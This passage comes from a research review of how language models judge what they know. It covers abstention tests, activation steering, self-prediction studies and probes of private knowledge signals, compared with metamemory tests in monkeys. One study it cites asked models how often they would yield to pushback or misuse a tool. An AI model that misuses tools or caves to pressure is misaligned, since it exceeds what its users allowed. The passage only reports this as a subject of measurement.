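Kumaran and colleagues do not report how many of the declined questions each model got right when it had to answer. The last column estimates this from the totals, using the same formula as for the monkeys. The estimate assumes that a model gives the same answers in both phases to the questions it doesn't decline. This is only roughly true, since GPT-4o's top choice among the four real options stayed the same in 82% of trials.

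The table uses the published counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These counts don't match the accuracy on chosen questions that Kumaran and colleagues report, which is 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen. Gemma's reported accuracy would be correct if its shares of errors and abstentions had been swapped. Its gap would then be 5.4 points and its accuracy on declined questions about 43%.

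All four models did better on the questions they chose to answer, and three of them gained about as much as Nasrini and colleagues' monkeys. But the models were poor at picking which questions to decline. They would have been right on half to two-thirds of the questions they declined, while guessing would have been right on a quarter. DeepSeek declined 82% of the questions and gained 9 points.

GPT-4o could have used its own probabilities to choose much better which questions to decline. On the questions used for rescaling, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had declined the same share of questions, but always the ones it was least sure of, it would have been right on roughly 94% of the rest instead of 69%. This estimate assumes that its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. The instruction to play safe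 may explain why GPT-4o declined so many questions, but not why it declined so many that it was fairly sure about.

### What predicted the abstentions

Kumaran and colleagues used logistic regression to predict each abstention from the model's confidence in the forced phase, and compared this with three alternatives:

- **Difficulty** was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each time.
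- **A retrieval score** measured how closely the question matched the articles that a Wikipedia search returned for it.
- **Wording** consisted of ten numbers summarising the meaning and form of the question.

For GPT-4o, confidence was the best predictor of whether it abstained. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. On a common scale, the effect of confidence was 0.99, compared with 0.11 for difficulty, 0.10 for retrieval and 0.11 for the strongest wording measure.

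The table gives the results for each model. The odds of abstaining are the chance of abstaining divided by the chance of answering. The measure of fit is 0 if the predictors are useless and 1 if they predict every abstention.

| Model | Fall in the odds of abstaining per 10 points of confidence | Fit with difficulty alone | Fit with confidence added | Confidence at which it abstained half the time |
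|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.019 | 0.109 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 0.026 | 0.084 | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 42% | 0.017 | 0.139 | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 36% | 0.011 | 0.088 | 68% |

The odds for GPT-4o come from a regression on confidence alone, while the other odds come from regressions that also control for difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues say they derived GPT-4o's 77% from that same confidence-only regression, but the published coefficients give 56%.

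Confidence improved the fit considerably for every model, but the best fit is only 0.139. Most of what determines whether a model abstains on a particular question therefore remains unexplained, which is consistent with the weak choices in the first table.

The three alternatives are also weak stand-ins for an onlooker. The difficulty measure, GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, gives an outside view of the question for the other three models, but for GPT-4o it measures the model's own knowledge and so isn't a public cue. Once the researchers added each model's own confidence, difficulty no longer significantly predicted abstention by DeepSeek or Qwen, though it still did for Gemma. The Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions, and the ten wording measures captured only 23% of the variation in the summaries they came from. An onlooker who could read and understand the question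 would have much more information, as Gemini did when Ackerman asked it to predict Claude's results.

Kumaran and colleagues had the data for a stricter test, because four models had answered the same questions. If Qwen's confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions as well as GPT-4o's own confidence did, the abstentions would reflect something about the questions that both models could detect. The study doesn't report this comparison. Gemma's accuracy over 20 runs correlated only moderately (0.44) with GPT-4o's, so the models differ in which questions they tend to get right.

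### Changing the confidence signal inside Gemma

Confidence and abstention could go together because something else influences both. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to alter the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers picked 25 questions on which Gemma had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it had preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then calculated the average difference in Gemma's activity between the groups. They could add this difference to Gemma's activity on other questions to make it more confident, or subtract it to make it less confident.

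On a set of 500 questions, Gemma abstained on 28% without steering, 7% with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% when it was most confident and 59.2% when it was most cautious. These figures imply that it got about 51% right on the extra questions it answered when most confident but not when most cautious, which fits the estimate that it would have been right on about half the questions it normally declined.

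The experiment shows that this pattern of activity affects abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern represents Gemma's confidence in what it knows. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, and they recorded the activity while Gemma could abstain. Part of the pattern may therefore simply be a tendency to pick or avoid the fifth option. They used this phase because steering usually works best when the pattern comes from the situation in which it will be applied. A pattern from the forced phase, where Gemma couldn't abstain, would have tested more cleanly whether confidence itself matters.

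Kumaran and colleagues also estimate that 67% of the steering's effect came from probability moving from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. Measuring how much probability moved between the two is therefore almost the same as measuring the choice itself, so we should expect that movement to account for most of the effect.

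### Telling a model when to abstain

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to estimate the probability that their answer was right, without writing the number down, and to answer only if it was above a stated threshold. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Varying it serves the same purpose as varying the size of the guaranteed reward would in a test with monkeys.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the forced phase still predicted its abstentions, with about the same effect as the threshold and five times the effect of the retrieval score. But GPT-4o didn't follow the instruction precisely. A model that is 80% confident should answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The corresponding thresholds were 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma. Raising the threshold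 by 10 points improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1 point.

Gemma hardly reacted to the wording that worked for the other models, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a regression can't show what predicts abstentions when there are hardly any. But it means the conclusion that confidence guided abstention in every model applies only to models that the wording got to abstain.

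### What the decline option meant

In the second phase, the instructions told the models to abstain if no option was clearly correct, because there might not be a correct one. Hampton's monkeys declined tests before seeing the test images. A model following these instructions was more like a monkey that looks over the test images, doesn't find the one it saw earlier and concludes that it isn't there. This judgment about the options still depends on memory, because a model that knew the answer would recognise it in the list. But a model could abstain because it was fairly sure that all four options were wrong, rather than because it didn't know the answer.

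The last phase partly addresses this objection. In that phase, the fifth option meant asking a better-informed model for advice, and the instructions did not imply that the right answer might be missing, yet confidence still predicted abstention.

Another problem is where the confidence signal comes from. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* describes the probability of a model's answer as a measure of fluency, which exists only once the model has produced the answer. A fluent wrong answer therefore gets high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability of a single option number, so length and phrasing hardly matter, but their signal also comes from the process that picks the answer. If no answer stands out, the model abstains because the alternatives are weak. The response-strength model explains the monkeys' choices in the same way, which reopens the dispute over whether a threshold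 on strength is enough for metamemory. Kumaran and colleagues consider their findings consistent with accounts in which confidence comes directly from the evidence behind the answer, but say the findings do not rule out separate monitoring at a later stage.

### When reasoning makes the judgment concurrent

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may produce two conflicting dates, fail to settle on one and then abstain. By then it has already attempted the test, so its decision to abstain is a concurrent judgment in the terms used for monkeys. It also has more evidence for that judgment than a monkey that sees the test images, because it can read its own draft.

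If a model writes that it is undecided between 1931 and 1934, an onlooker who knows nothing about cycling can predict that it will abstain. The written reasoning works like the monkey's wavering between images, which Hampton classes as a behavioural cue. The model may have consulted its memory to write the draft, but it could then decide to abstain using only the draft.

Models' reports about their own settings can easily mislead. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, after writing a sentence. Later work found that the reports followed the style of the sentence. When researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting was.

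Most of the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study couldn't draft an answer before choosing, because the researchers limited GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen to three tokens. They allowed DeepSeek 5,000 because it wrote at length even when told to give only a number, so it may have attempted the questions in writing before abstaining on 82% of them. Even the other three made concurrent judgments, because they were given the four answers before they chose.

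A prospective judgment has to come before the model writes anything and before it sees any possible answers. Hampton faulted a study of orangutans on similar grounds. The apes chose before the final test, but they could already see the test objects, so he doubted that the choice was prospective.

The question is harder to withhold than the answers, because a model has to know what it is being asked. An experimenter could solve this by combining the timing of Hampton's trial with the fine-tuning design, in which a model learns about a random half of a set of invented people. The experimenter would give the model one of the names and let it accept or decline a question about that person before showing it the question.

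A model might still recall an answer internally before it responds. This would not disqualify the judgment, because Hampton thinks one way a monkey could monitor its memory is to try to recall the sample and notice whether it succeeds.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early attempt at a prospective measure, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, without reference to any proposed answer. The models did this well and partly generalized to new kinds of task, although their probabilities there matched their accuracy less closely. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint.

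A model estimates P(IK) before it answers, which is the right time for this test. But a model trained to do this could learn that it usually gets questions about, say, minor sports results wrong, which is a public cue. To tell whether the estimate draws on anything more, we would need to know how well another model could make the same estimate.

### A second model as the onlooker

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of that behaviour. The study did not test abstention, but it applied a demanding version of Hampton's standard, because the second model had been trained on examples of the first model's behaviour.

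"Looking Inward" asked models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even or odd, or what the second character of a reply would be. The models couldn't reason in writing first, and each prediction was checked against what the model actually did in a separate conversation. Without extra training, models did no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its average accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

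The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If a model can learn about itself only from a record of its behaviour, the second model should predict that behaviour just as well. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable and had been trained on Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised description of itself. The advantage in self-prediction did not extend to complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

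Binder and colleagues suggest that the models might simulate themselves. If Llama were asked whether its next number would be even, it could work out the number internally and check it without writing it down. This would give Llama an advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's answers, because GPT-4o can only work out what it would say itself and adjust for what it has learned about Llama.

### When the onlooker is nearly identical

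One weakness of the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is that models trained on different data may predict each other badly just because they are different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) dealt with this by including onlookers that were almost copies of the subject.

In one study, researchers tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one is grammatical. A model's probabilities for the two sentences show which it would be more likely to write. The researchers compared this preference with the model's answer when they asked it which sentence was better. If a model can inspect its knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

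A model's replies matched its own probabilities better than those of very different models, but they matched the probabilities of similar models about as well. They matched its own probabilities no better than those of a model that differed only in the random numbers from which its training had started. The researchers also found no sign of privileged access in a second task, predicting the next word. Models did well on grammar by both methods, yet the two agreed only weakly on individual pairs (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model may therefore use different knowledge to answer a question about a sentence than to write one.

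Binder and colleagues' result is compatible with this one. A model that predicts itself by simulation should do so better than a very different model could, but another model running nearly the same computation would reach nearly the same prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but neither study shows that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

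A near-twin is also harder to beat than the onlooker Hampton had in mind. His onlooker sees what anybody could see, such as the length of the delay, but has none of the monkey's memories. A twin trained on the same text would share the model's memories, so it could predict the model's abstentions without any public cue. Failing to beat a twin therefore doesn't show that a model relies on public cues. To meet Hampton's standard, the model needs to beat an onlooker that reads the question equally well but knows different facts.

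Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behavior well only after being trained to, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. A model may contain information about itself that it can't use without training, much as Hampton's monkeys had to learn what the decline symbol did.

### Later attempts to find an advantage

Newer studies have not settled this question. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their own internal workings or those of other models. A model explained its own workings better than other models did, even when the others were more capable. Among the other models, those more similar to the target explained it better, as one would expect from Song and colleagues' results.

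*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and on the same kind of claims about each other's. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.

*Strangers to Themselves* adds a control that requires no training. It asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour just as well as its answers about itself. The most capable models showed no clear sign of better self-knowledge. Training a model on its own record taught it to make narrow predictions, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

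Reviewers have therefore been cautious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models, so they may be reasoning about models in general.

Predicting one's own style or behaviour under pressure differs from knowing whether one remembers a fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing memory in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity at the end of a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Like P(IK), this measure is taken before any answer exists. They then trained similar classifiers on the activity of other models reading the same question.

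The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Over all the questions, a model's own activity predicted its success about as well as activity from the most predictive of the other models. By Hampton's standard, this would suggest that the classifiers were detecting public information, such as the difficulty of the question.

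But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Gemma's activity predicts whether Gemma will succeed, it will also help predict whether Llama will, because the two usually succeed or fail together. Predictions of Llama's success from Gemma's activity can therefore be good, which would hide any advantage of using Llama's own activity.

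Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better, by about 5%, and the advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and question set. There was no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage began to appear in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from looking up a particular memory. Success in mathematics may depend more on how hard the problem is for any model.

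The two models got opposite results on these questions, so any information in the onlooker's activity about its own success is misleading about the other model's. This handicaps the onlooker, so the 5% advantage is better evidence that the private signal exists than a measure of how useful it is.

Ashuach and colleagues didn't let the models abstain, so they couldn't test whether abstentions follow the private signal. Kumaran and colleagues did let them abstain, but compared the models' confidence only with weak onlookers. Combining the two designs would test directly whether abstentions follow the private signal. A second model, trained on which questions the first had declined, would predict the first model's later abstentions on questions that only one of them can answer. If the first model's own confidence predicted those abstentions better than the second model did, knowledge of the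 question alone could not explain them.
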